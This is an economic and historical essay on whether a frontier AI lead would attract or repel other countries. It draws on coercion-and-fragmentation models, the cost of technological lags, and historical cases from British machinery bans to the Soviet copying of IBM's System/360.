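The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. At extreme fragmentation, the paper's formula for the cost of cross-border investment gives about 0.011, but its text uses 0.048. The model measures harm from barriers to investment rather than harm from using older AI.

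### What does a lag cost each year?

How much output a country loses by using older AI depends mostly on how fast AI is raising output. Suppose AI raises productivity by a fraction *g* each year in a country using the newest systems, and another country gets the same systems *L* years later. If nothing else differs, the second country's output is lower by a fraction 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*L*).

| Yearly gain from AI | Six months behind | One year behind | Three years behind |
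|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 4% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 25% |
| 30% | 12% | 23% | 54% |
| 100% | 29% | 50% | 88% |

The country loses this share of its output every year, but the share doesn't grow as long as the lag and the yearly gain stay the same. The 4% row is close to the most optimistic forecast the Council of Economic Advisers collected, a 45% gain over about ten years. At that pace, being six months behind costs about 2% of output, roughly what many countries spend on their armed forces. A government worried about depending on a foreign supplier might well pay that much to avoid doing so.

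A six-month lag probably costs less than the table's figure. Companies often take longer than that to start using a new model, so many would be running older systems even with full access to the frontier. But at a yearly gain of 30%, a three-year lag would cost a country more than half its output, which few governments could defend for long.

In the contests Leicht describes, a short lag can matter much more. In the American and British hacking tests, for instance, Kimi K3 never managed the most severe kind of attack, which the best closed models achieved repeatedly. The side with the better system may win nearly every such contest, so a country could reasonably want frontier AI for its cyber defences and use older models for everything else.

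A country that loses all access to new systems falls another year behind every year, unlike one that only gets them late. If new systems raise output by 4% a year, the country's output after ten years would be about 32% lower than if it had kept up. With a yearly gain of 10%, it would be 61% lower. No country now has to choose between the American frontier and nothing, because Chinese developers keep releasing models that are only a few months behind. If they stopped, or fell years behind, the leader's system would attract other countries much more strongly.

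## Why might dominance drive countries away instead?

The cost of switching to the leader's system and then depending on it, *c*, probably isn't fixed, although the formula for joining treated it that way. A country that can choose among several AI suppliers has little to fear from any one of them, but if the others lose their customers and close, the last supplier can demand almost anything. The leader's success may therefore give other countries a reason to stay away.

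Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model this problem in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). Their main example is finance, where American and allied institutions run most of the systems that banks use to pay each other across borders. The argument applies to any industry where bigger systems work better. The three economists include AI among these industries in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

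### Why joining can be a trap

Banks want to use the payment system that other banks use, so a single worldwide system is efficient. For the same reason, national alternatives stay small and second-rate. The owner of the dominant system can then threaten to exclude a country's banks unless they pay or their government makes a political concession.

Governments decide which AI systems to subsidize or restrict before the hegemon makes its demands. By the time it makes them, it is too late to build a domestic system.

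Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to the leader's system is worth 100 a year to a country. A home system would be worth 70 if all the country's banks used it, but only 50 if they neglected it. Once the country has joined the leader's system and neglected its own, leaving would give it only 50, so the leader can demand nearly 50 a year for continued access. The country ends up with little more than 50, when it could have had 70 by banning the leader's system and subsidizing its own.

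A country can't escape the leader's threats by using both payment systems. In the model, every payment through the leader's system takes business from the home system and makes the home system worse. Since the leader will take all the gains from membership anyway, each government does best by banning the leader's system completely. No country joins, so the leader has no one to threaten.

Everyone is worse off than they could have been. The countries get 70 each from systems that don't connect, and the leader gets nothing. No government considers the harm to others when deciding whether to leave. Each departure makes the shared system less useful to the remaining members, which gives them another reason to leave. An earlier version of the paper, *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (2024), calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

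Governments have to limit a country's dependence on foreign AI because companies won't. A hospital choosing an AI supplier considers its own costs, but not how dependent the country is becoming. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton and colleagues point out that a hegemon can exploit this by pressing companies directly, since a concession may do a company little harm and still be worth a lot to the hegemon.

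Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on a single hegemon taking everything it can. In the paper's more general model, countries only shift partly away from the hegemon, and they have no reason to intervene where their policies can't affect prices or economies of scale.

### When restraint pays

If the leader could promise to take only a fifth of the 100, the country would keep 80, which is more than the 70 it gets alone, and the leader would get 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which the leader gains by limiting its own demands as long as others believe the limit will last.

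They suggest that the IMF and the World Trade Organization have served this purpose for the United States, because rules that bind the strongest member reassure the others. They also think both Washington and Beijing now threaten other countries far more than they used to. In a speech that Fishman quotes in Foreign Affairs, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned of integration becoming "the source of your subordination".

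Amodei's proposed bargain is weak because his coalition would make its offer only after it had won military superiority, when it would be hard for anyone to make it keep its word.

### Why the last few percent matter so much

A supplier's power rises steeply as it nears full control. If it cuts a country off, the average price of what the country buys from abroad rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

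Here ω is the share of those foreign purchases that the supplier controls, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign source with another. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for finance, which is hard to replace, and 6 for everything else. The last column below applies their full formula to an average country, which can also fall back on its own banks.

| Share controlled | Price multiple, finance | Price multiple, other goods and services | Loss of profits if finance stops |
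|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3% |
| 75% | 5.9 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 99% | 366 | 2.5 | 26% |

(The losses are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.)

Under the formula, a supplier whose control falls from 95% to 85% loses about 40% of its power over the average country, so it can still do nearly 60% as much damage as before. Clayton and colleagues are more optimistic in their IMF article, where they say that a rival with a 10% market share is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure.

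The power the leader loses doesn't pass to its rival, because a supplier with 10% of the market has very little leverage. A country can therefore buy a little from China to protect itself from the United States without becoming dependent on China.

Chips are probably at the steep end of this curve. Most third countries buy almost entirely American designs, so the first sizeable Chinese exports would weaken Washington's hold more than later ones. The curve should be much flatter for models, because a Chinese open-weight model can replace an American one for many purposes. Nobody seems to have estimated σ for either.

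### Where each side's leverage comes from

Clayton and colleagues use 2019 trade data to estimate how much each country's producers would lose if a bloc cut them off. The American bloc includes the eurozone, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Chinese bloc consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Syria.

| Target | Loss to American coalition | Part from finance | Loss to Chinese coalition | Part from finance |
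|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 37.2% | 26.6 | 5.7% | 1.3 |
| Singapore | 34.0% | 13.6 | 8.2% | 3.2 |
| Mexico | 25.7% | 8.2 | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Vietnam | 12.0% | 1.4 | 7.0% | 0.1 |
| Brazil | 5.7% | 1.4 | 1.2% | 0.0 |
| India | 4.9% | 1.0 | 1.9% | 0.1 |

China's leverage comes almost entirely from manufacturing. Finance makes up only about 5% of an average country's spending, but it gives the American side far more leverage than that share would suggest. Still, of the 25 countries in the 2026 estimates for the American coalition, only the United Arab Emirates would lose more from finance than from everything else, so the 2024 version's summary overstates the role of finance when it describes American dominance as working primarily through it.

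These percentages are losses of profits, and profits make up a fifth of national income in a simple case of the model. Brazil's 5.7% would then be about 1% of its national income, a loss that a government might accept to avoid a humiliating concession.

Allies supply most of the American leverage over China. Acting alone, the United States could cost Chinese producers 0.6% of their profits, while China could cost American producers 1.0%. With their coalitions, the figures rise to 4.2% and 1.1%. These estimates are a poor guide to AI itself because they predate the AI boom and group chips, lithography machines and rare earths with all other goods, which hides the inputs that are hardest to replace.

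### Adding fear to the formula

The fear of dependence fits easily into the earlier formula. Let the cost of depending on the leader rise with its share of adopters, so that *c* = *c*0 + *d* × *s*L. A larger *d* means that countries are more afraid of a dominant supplier. If every country uses one of the two systems, *s*F is 1 − *s*L, and a country joins the leader when:

quality gap > *c*0 + *b* + (*d* − 2*b*) × *s*L

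Each new member makes the next more likely to join if *d* is less than 2*b*, because the network benefit then outweighs the fear, and less likely to join if *d* is greater than 2*b*.

If *b* = 2, *c*0 = 5 and *d* = 6, the required gap rises from 8 when the leader has half the market to 8.6 when it has 80%. Without the fear, it falls from 5 to 3.8 over the same range.

Fear also makes adoption much more gradual. The table shows the quality gap the leader needs to reach each share when *c*0 is spread evenly between 2 and 8, as *c* was in the earlier table.

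| Leader's share | No fear (*d* = 0) | Fear (*d* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 |

The cost of dependence probably doesn't rise in a straight line, because power rises steeply near full control. Suppose instead that the cost is 5 + ln(1 / (1 − *s*L)), with *b* still at 2. The required gap then falls from 5.7 at half the market to 5.4 at three-quarters, as popularity attracts more members, before rising to 6.2 at 95% and 7.6 at 99%. The leader's system would spread quickly and then stall, leaving a few determined holdouts. All these numbers are invented, but that outcome seems more plausible than either an even split or everyone joining.

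### Payments, rare earths and gas

Russia began preparing for financial sanctions after it seized Crimea in 2014. It built its own bank messaging system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% to 84%, and that its financial power over Russia roughly halved. By their formula, the lower share alone would have cut that power by only about a third. The rest of the drop comes from Russia spending less on foreign finance overall.

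They think this may partly explain why the 2022 sanctions did less damage than many expected. The evidence is shaky, because another trade dataset shows almost no change in the coalition's share. Russia also kept selling oil and gas, which probably helped it at least as much as the new payment links.

China's payment system, CIPS, is the larger alternative. Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* cites Bloomberg calculations that CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. An economist at Standard Chartered told Bloomberg that the number of member banks may matter more than the annual total, because the priority is being able to move payments to CIPS easily when needed. By that reasoning, CIPS improves its members' outside option even when they hardly use it.

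CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, is still only a partial way around SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that Western governments use to enforce sanctions. By August 2026 CIPS had 1,853 participants, but only 211 of them were direct, according to Xinhua. The French bank Natixis pointed out in May that the others have to send their instructions through SWIFT. Natixis also doubts that sanctions evasion explains CIPS's recent growth, because yuan payments through SWIFT were rising too.

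With rare earths, countries reacted strongly and then lost interest. In 2010 China, which mined over 90% of the world's supply, cut its export quotas, and shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute at sea. As prices soared, Japan helped finance an Australian producer, and manufacturers found ways to use less. But prices collapsed, and the owner of the main American mine went bankrupt in 2015. China continued to dominate refining. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* describes how European negotiators were still asking Beijing for more predictable rare-earth export licences in October 2026.

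Europe broke its dependence on Russian gas, which fell from more than 40% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 to less than a fifth by 2024. During the switch, gas prices peaked in August 2022 at more than ten times their usual level, and governments spent heavily to protect households and factories. Europe managed to switch because Norway, the United States and others had gas to sell, and because Russia had itself cut off much of the supply. The United States is now Europe's largest supplier of liquefied gas, so Europe has replaced part of its dependence on Russia with dependence on the United States.

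In all three cases countries looked for alternatives, which supports the theory. How far they got depended on whether other suppliers existed and whether the threat remained apparent. A leader that keeps its prices low and makes few threats might never provoke other countries to look for alternatives. The cases are also a biased sample, since a supplier that never used its power wouldn't appear among them, and none involved a product improving as fast as AI.

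### Fear doesn't always lead to action

The EU has had a law against economic coercion since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to push the EU or one of its members into a particular choice. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, exclusion from public contracts or limits on intellectual property and financial services, according to the European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* (2023). French officials suggested in February 2026 that the EU could also target American technology companies, according to AFP's *France says EU has the tools to hit back at Trump*.

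But the EU had still not used this law in January 2026, when President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs to obtain Greenland, according to TV BUS's *¿Cuál es el instrumento anticoerción, la “bazuca” de la UE*. Before the EU can retaliate, at least 15 of its 27 members must agree that coercion is taking place. GTPO lists 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven countries, and 12 members don't appear in the data.

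In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) conclude that the obstacle is political, because Europe already has the legal powers it needs. The Commission is also preparing a measure that would encourage companies to buy critical products from more than one country. That measure would be closer to the model's defence, which works only if a country prepares before it is threatened.

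The governments in the model anticipate coercion and act immediately, but real governments have to persuade voters and allies to make sacrifices now for protection they may never need. Dependence can therefore grow well past the point where a cautious government would have stopped it.

### Would a big enough lead overcome the fear?

Suppose the leader's AI improves so much that access is worth 200 to a country instead of 100, while the country's home system is still worth 70 with investment and 50 without. If the leader takes a fifth of the value of access, joining leaves the country with 160, far more than the 70 it gets by staying out. If the leader takes everything it can, joining still leaves the country with only 50, less than it gets by staying out, because the leader can now demand 150.

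So a bigger lead attracts other countries only if they expect to keep some of the gains. A bigger lead also lets the leader take more. When access was worth 100, the leader could take at most 30 because it had to leave the country at least 70. When access is worth 200, the leader can take up to 130 and still leave the country as well off as it would be on its own. Claim B therefore requires both a large lead and a credible limit on the leader's demands, though the limit can be looser as the lead grows.

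Competition among American developers partly provides that limit, since a customer who dislikes one company's terms can switch to another. But it does not protect customers from the US government, whose order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off every foreign customer at once. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski argues that the contest over access to AI is now also between Washington and its own allies.

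Staying outside could also become worse for a country. If foreign competitors with better AI ruin its exporters, the home system might be worth 40 instead of 70, and the leader could take up to 160. The model also leaves out military force, which a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could use instead of offering a deal.

A large lead might weaken the leader's other sources of power. The United States now has an advantage in finance, research and higher education. An essay in American Affairs suggests that advanced AI could make these much cheaper and shift value to scarce inputs that the country doesn't control. The essay also considers the opposite possibility, that the first country to automate most work would remain supreme indefinitely.

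### What would an AI backup cost?

Clayton and colleagues advise countries to diversify only the few inputs where they are most exposed. For AI models, this looks cheap. By the earlier calculation, running a whole economy on AI that is six months old costs about 2% of output if AI raises productivity by 4% a year, and 12% if AI raises productivity by 30% a year. Running only a tenth of the economy on it would cost roughly 0.2% or 1.2% of output, plus the hardware.

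Hardware is the difficult part, because a downloaded Chinese model will usually still need American-designed chips. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* compares computing power to SWIFT, since whoever controls either one can watch its users and shut them out.

However, the two threats take effect at different speeds. Within a day, a government can cut off a model that runs in American data centres. If it blocks chip sales, the chips already installed abroad keep working, and the buyer falls behind gradually. A country with its own chips and a downloaded model would have time to negotiate or find another supplier.

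A backup for AI also costs more to keep ready than one for payments. A payment network can handle a sudden rush of messages without much extra equipment. An AI backup that ran a tenth of a country's AI work would need ten times as many chips to run all of it, and chips left idle for emergencies would be out of date within a few years. A full backup would be very expensive for any country, so most would be sensible to keep enough computing power at home for hospitals, the electricity grid and the armed forces, and rent the rest.

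## How have past technological leads been lost?

Whether an AI lead would last depends heavily on how fast the technology leaks. Nobody has measured this well, but older technologies offer some evidence. Sytsma writes that history's commanding technological leads "have always eroded", citing Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Both did erode, but Britain's took about a century to disappear and America's less than thirty years. Most countries never caught up with either leader.

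### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial technology at home. An act of 1696 banned the export of machines for knitting stockings, and an act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. From 1774 Parliament extended the export ban to textile machinery and then to tools for making iron and steel goods. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the government's journal, the ban covered even parts, models and plans. A ship's captain who knowingly carried banned tools had to pay £100, and a customs officer who let them through also lost his job.

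Skilled workers and machines left Britain despite laws against it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machinery from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When customs officers there asked if he had sworn a false oath to leave, he answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames the person who demands the oath.

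Foreign governments encouraged the spread of British technology. France and the young United States smuggled in blueprints and machines and hired British engineers, as Japan did later, according to *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023).

In 1824 Parliament gave skilled workers the right to emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machinery. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, one speaker complained that skilled machine makers were emigrating every day to build abroad the machines they could not export. Officials softened the ban by licensing many exports case by case.

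William Gladstone, the minister for trade, moved to abolish Britain's ban on exporting machinery in August 1843. According to Hansard, he told the House of Commons that exporters were taking machines apart and shipping the pieces separately. Customs officers could seize a piece, but it was useless without the rest, so the owner could buy it back for almost nothing and export it. A witness had said he could export Edinburgh Castle this way, the Earl of Dalhousie told the House of Lords.

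Gladstone also estimated how much the ban hurt Britain's competitors. When foreign manufacturers had to rely on smuggled machines, they paid about 50% more for them than British manufacturers did. Once Belgium had its own machine makers, the difference fell to 20–30%. Most of that was freight and import duties, which foreign manufacturers would have paid even without a ban, so the ban itself accounted for only 5–10%. Because machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods, the ban raised a competitor's costs by half a percent at most.

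Britain's controls on machinery exports had also helped to create an export industry in Belgium, whose machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. But machine makers told Gladstone that Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery after Britain relaxed the controls, because local firms couldn't compete with Lancashire.

Gladstone probably understated what the ban on machinery exports achieved, because he wanted it repealed and took some of his evidence from machine makers who would profit from repeal. A 50% surcharge must have slowed some early followers. The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed repeal, pointed out that if machines were already leaving freely, ending the ban could hardly create a large new export trade. He wanted machine makers to tell officials who their customers were, much like today's checks on chip buyers. The Lords passed the repeal on 21 August 1843, according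 to Hansard.

Britain kept its lead for decades after the bans ended. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 20% in 1860 to 23% in 1880. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had done so by 1913. The Americans had the machinery soon after Slater's voyage, but they took more than a century to overtake Britain.

### Who could use the machines?

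According to Juhász and Steinwender, only a few countries had caught up with British incomes by the First World War. Anyone could buy British machines after 1843, so access to machinery can't explain why the other countries hadn't caught up. One explanation is that people also needed to read about the technology in a language they knew. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

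Japan started in a similar position. It opened to foreign trade in 1858 and began sweeping reforms in 1868, but in 1883 about four-fifths of its exports were still unprocessed goods. Western manuals were hard to translate because Japanese had no words for many of the things they described. One lord's adviser, who read Dutch but not English, had to wait a year for a Dutch translation of an English book on cotton spinning before he could plan Japan's first spinning mill.

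The Japanese government produced dictionaries with new technical terms built from Chinese characters, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for telegraph. It also employed most of the translators. Japan had translated eight Western technical books before 1860 and 608 by 1900. Between 1883 and 1896, the share of manufactured goods in Japanese exports roughly tripled, to around 60%.

The timing alone is weak evidence, since a growing industry also creates demand for manuals. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries by how closely the wording of their technical manuals matched British patents from 1780 to 1852. The match was close for textiles, which the new technology had transformed, and poor for charcoal, which it had hardly changed. In Japan, industries one standard deviation higher on this measure increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity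 1.2 points faster.

This pattern appeared in Japan only after the wave of translation. It also appeared, more weakly, in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, but not on average elsewhere. Japan's general reforms are therefore unlikely to explain it, though the government was also setting up state-owned cotton mills and shipyards with British machinery, which would have favoured some of the same industries. Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to written knowledge may have been necessary but was not sufficient. Italy fits that conclusion, since it had thousands of technical books but industrialized late.

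### Arrival is not catching up

New technologies now reach other countries much sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

A country can have a technology without using much of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives from how much it is used by comparing growth curves for 25 technologies in 139 countries. A country's curve for telephones shifts to the right if they arrive late, and down if the country has fewer telephones for the size of its economy even in the long run. The average delay was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet.

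The table gives values calculated from their fitted trends. Individual technologies scatter widely around them.

| Year of invention | Delay in Western countries | Delay elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

New technologies came to reach non-Western countries almost as soon as Western ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used them widened. Comin and Mestieri put non-Western countries' average intensity of use at 47% of the Western level, though that average seems to include Western countries. Excluding them, the average is about 36%.

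They calculate that these two trends explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries. Average Western income rose from 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. A lead can therefore grow for nearly two centuries while the technology behind it spreads everywhere.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in 17 years. This is compatible with the widening gap in the table, because the gap for each technology can shrink as it ages while newer technologies start with larger gaps.

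The gap between advanced and developing countries in how intensively they use new technologies may have stopped widening. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to recent technologies and found that developing countries used 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones. But their figures for mobile networks count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they measure availability better than use.

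AI reached other countries even faster. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. Building on other countries' inventions is still much harder than using them. WIPO finds that the United States reuses 70% of China's breakthrough inventions within five years, while China reuses less than 5% of America's. The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with how quickly DeepSeek reproduced American advances in AI, but WIPO relies heavily on patents, which miss methods that companies copy without patenting anything.

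### How America lost its lead in chips and regained it

American engineers invented the integrated circuit in 1958–59, and American companies dominated the chip market through the 1970s. Their Japanese competitors had been licensing American patents since the 1950s. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government funded joint research by five large electronics companies on how to make the next generation of chips.

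By 1980 Japanese companies were making better memory chips than American ones. Hewlett-Packard reported that year that the best American supplier's chips failed more than four times as often as those from its Japanese suppliers. Intel, which had pioneered this kind of memory, stopped making it in 1985. A year later Japanese companies overtook American ones in total chip sales. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls the fear in Washington that Japan would become the world's leading economic power.

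The American government responded with a 1986 agreement in which Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to buy more foreign ones. In 1987, the United States imposed 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics, saying that Japan had broken the agreement. It also put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies.

By 1993 American companies were back in first place, but they had not won back the memory market, where South Korea's Samsung took the lead. Intel had moved to microprocessors just as sales of personal computers took off, and other American companies designed chips for factories in Taiwan to make. It is unclear how much the government's measures contributed, since the growth of personal computers would have helped Intel anyway.

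This history is evidence against treating any technological lead as permanent, including the one Japan held in 1986. It is weaker evidence about rival blocs, because Japan was not a rival in the same sense. It depended on the United States for its defence and for much of its export market, which let Washington push it into a trade agreement, and Washington has less leverage over China.

Japan's economy didn't overtake America's even while Japan led in chips. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's explanation, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is that countries rise mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy, rather than by inventing it or dominating the newest industries. According to a summary of his argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Japan excelled at making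 semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists to put computers to work in other industries. Ding makes a similar argument about the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States gained more from spreading better ways of making machinery.

Ding's theory rests on a handful of cases, and each has other possible explanations. Japan's property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s, for instance, and its working-age population soon began to shrink. But the theory fits the diffusion data well, since how intensively countries used new technologies explains more of the twentieth century's income gaps than when those technologies arrived. If Ding is right, a country could have the best AI models and still fall behind one that trains more people to use slightly worse ones.

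### Four years as the only nuclear power

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American predictions of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led wartime science, had expected a capable rival to need three or four years to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it could take 20 years, partly because he believed that the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's good uranium ore. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

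Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet physicists could eventually have built a bomb without the stolen design, as they showed in 1951 by testing a lighter and more powerful one of their own.

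But the Soviet Union still had to build an industry, which spies could not supply. It needed uranium, a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium and a plant to separate the two. It seized uranium in Germany, opened mines in Eastern Europe and started its first production reactor in June 1948, little more than a year before its first bomb test. Groves had been right that materials would take longer to obtain than knowledge, but he had overestimated how scarce they were.

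The United States got little from its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had the bomb. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city supplied. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during these years.

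The United States failed to preserve its four-year nuclear monopoly partly because its arsenal was tiny. It had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. President Truman was also unwilling to threaten war to force the Soviet Union to disarm, though some in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured doing so. A larger arsenal or a more ruthless leader might have changed the outcome. The case still weakens the idea that a rival will give in as soon as the other side has an extraordinary weapon, because four years was too short to build many bombs or to agree on what to demand with them.

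The American monopoly also pushed an ally to develop its own bomb. British scientists had helped to build the first one, but a 1946 American law cut Britain off from further nuclear secrets. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

### Are complex weapons harder to copy now?

Gilli and Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (winter 2018/19) that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate, despite globalization and the internet. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. But China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli thought China was still struggling to match American jets.

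They attribute this to complexity. A modern fighter combines so many demanding parts that a small flaw in one can ruin the whole aircraft. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) explains that an engine with a 0.1% chance of failing is unacceptable in a single-engine plane. Much of the necessary skill comes from experience and doesn't appear in any blueprint. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli cite the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge that can't be written down is hard to steal.

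The Diplomat's critique *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that export controls and patents also slow imitation, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it can't copy. If controls explain much of the delay, copying itself may not have become so much harder. Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China has also begun building the J-20 with its own engines. Complexity seems to have delayed China by years but not stopped it.

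Ding explains one kind of success and Gilli and Gilli explain another, but both accounts trace success to skills that take a long time to build. Spreading computers through an economy takes many competent engineers, while building a jet engine takes a few companies with decades of practice. Making advanced chips is more like building the engine, and Huawei is still years behind Nvidia. Using AI in offices and factories is more like spreading computers, so a follower with a large, well-trained workforce could do it well with imported or open models.

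### What carries over to AI?

The countries that caught up with a leader, including the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, each had many engineers and a government determined to use them. China has both, so history suggests that an American lead over China would erode. Most other countries are more like the many that received each new technology but still fell further behind in using it, so history doesn't suggest that they would catch up.

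When the best technology improves by 2% a year, a country 42 years behind loses about 56% of its potential output. If AI raised productivity by 30% a year, a country just over three years behind would lose as much. A follower would then have much less time to respond before its losses became severe. AI may speed up some of the work of catching up, such as training staff and translating manuals, but a chip factory still takes years to build and longer to run well. The Soviet bomb project shows how quickly a government can build a new industry in an emergency. It is harder to say whether China could do the same for chips, because a few dozen bombs are militarily useful, while AI needs millions of processors that keep improving.

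**Self-improvement.** History is the weakest guide here to whether an AI lead would erode, because no past technology did most of its own research and development. British engineers used machine tools to build better machine tools, so industrial technology did help improve itself to some extent. But people still made the improvements, and people could emigrate, as Slater did. If AI systems did most of the research, much of a leader's expertise would sit on its own servers. Rivals could not gain that expertise through emigration, though somebody could steal a copy.

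Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model the day its developer releases it, whereas Slater had to rebuild a machine from memory and Japan needed decades to create a technical library. The model can also translate a manual or write the software to run a factory, so it supplies some of the skill that earlier followers had to teach their workers. But people who download the model don't learn everything its developer learned while training it, just as the new owner of a smuggled spinning machine didn't learn from it how to design the next one.

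A leader that keeps its best models closed but sells their outputs can still help its competitors. Gladstone described a similar problem in 1843, when Britain banned the export of some textile machines but freely sold its yarn, which German manufacturers made into cloth that competed with Britain's. He argued that if the ban on machines made sense, Britain should have banned yarn exports too. Distillation raises the same difficulty, except that it uses a model's outputs to help train a competing model, whereas yarn could only become cloth.

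## What happened to separate technology blocs that fell behind?

Most countries that caught up with Britain or the United States traded with them while catching up. A country that stays apart has fewer ways to learn and may fall further behind. If the collapse argument is right, such a country should eventually give up its separate technology and join the leader's system.

Seven cases offer some evidence. They can be compared by how far behind the separate system was, who kept it separate, how long it lasted and what ended it. The Soviet bloc is the closest match to the present. It was a nuclear-armed rival of the United States, had partner countries and its own computer industry, and faced Western export controls.

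### How the Soviet bloc came to copy IBM

In the mid-1960s, many Soviet computers couldn't run each other's programs. Twenty-six institutes designed computers and their parts, and more than thirty plants built them, according to computer-museum.ru's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Even the byte, the basic unit of data, had six bits on one machine and seven on another. Meanwhile, IBM had announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same software.

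In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended adopting the System/360's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs depend on. Soviet engineers would still have to design their own circuits, but their machines could then run existing Western programs, a collection the CIA described as the world's largest. The Soviet Union badly needed them. In 1969 the commission's chairman, A. A. Dorodnitsyn, said that Soviet software was roughly where American software had been in 1960.

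Some of the designers had doubts, and in 1969 one of the project's leaders, B. I. Rameev, proposed copying a related family of computers from the European companies ICL and Siemens, which were willing to help. Ministers and scientists decided that December to stay with IBM's design, and Rameev left. The museum's account comes from V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who opposed Rameev's proposal and later became chief designer, so it may favor the winning side.

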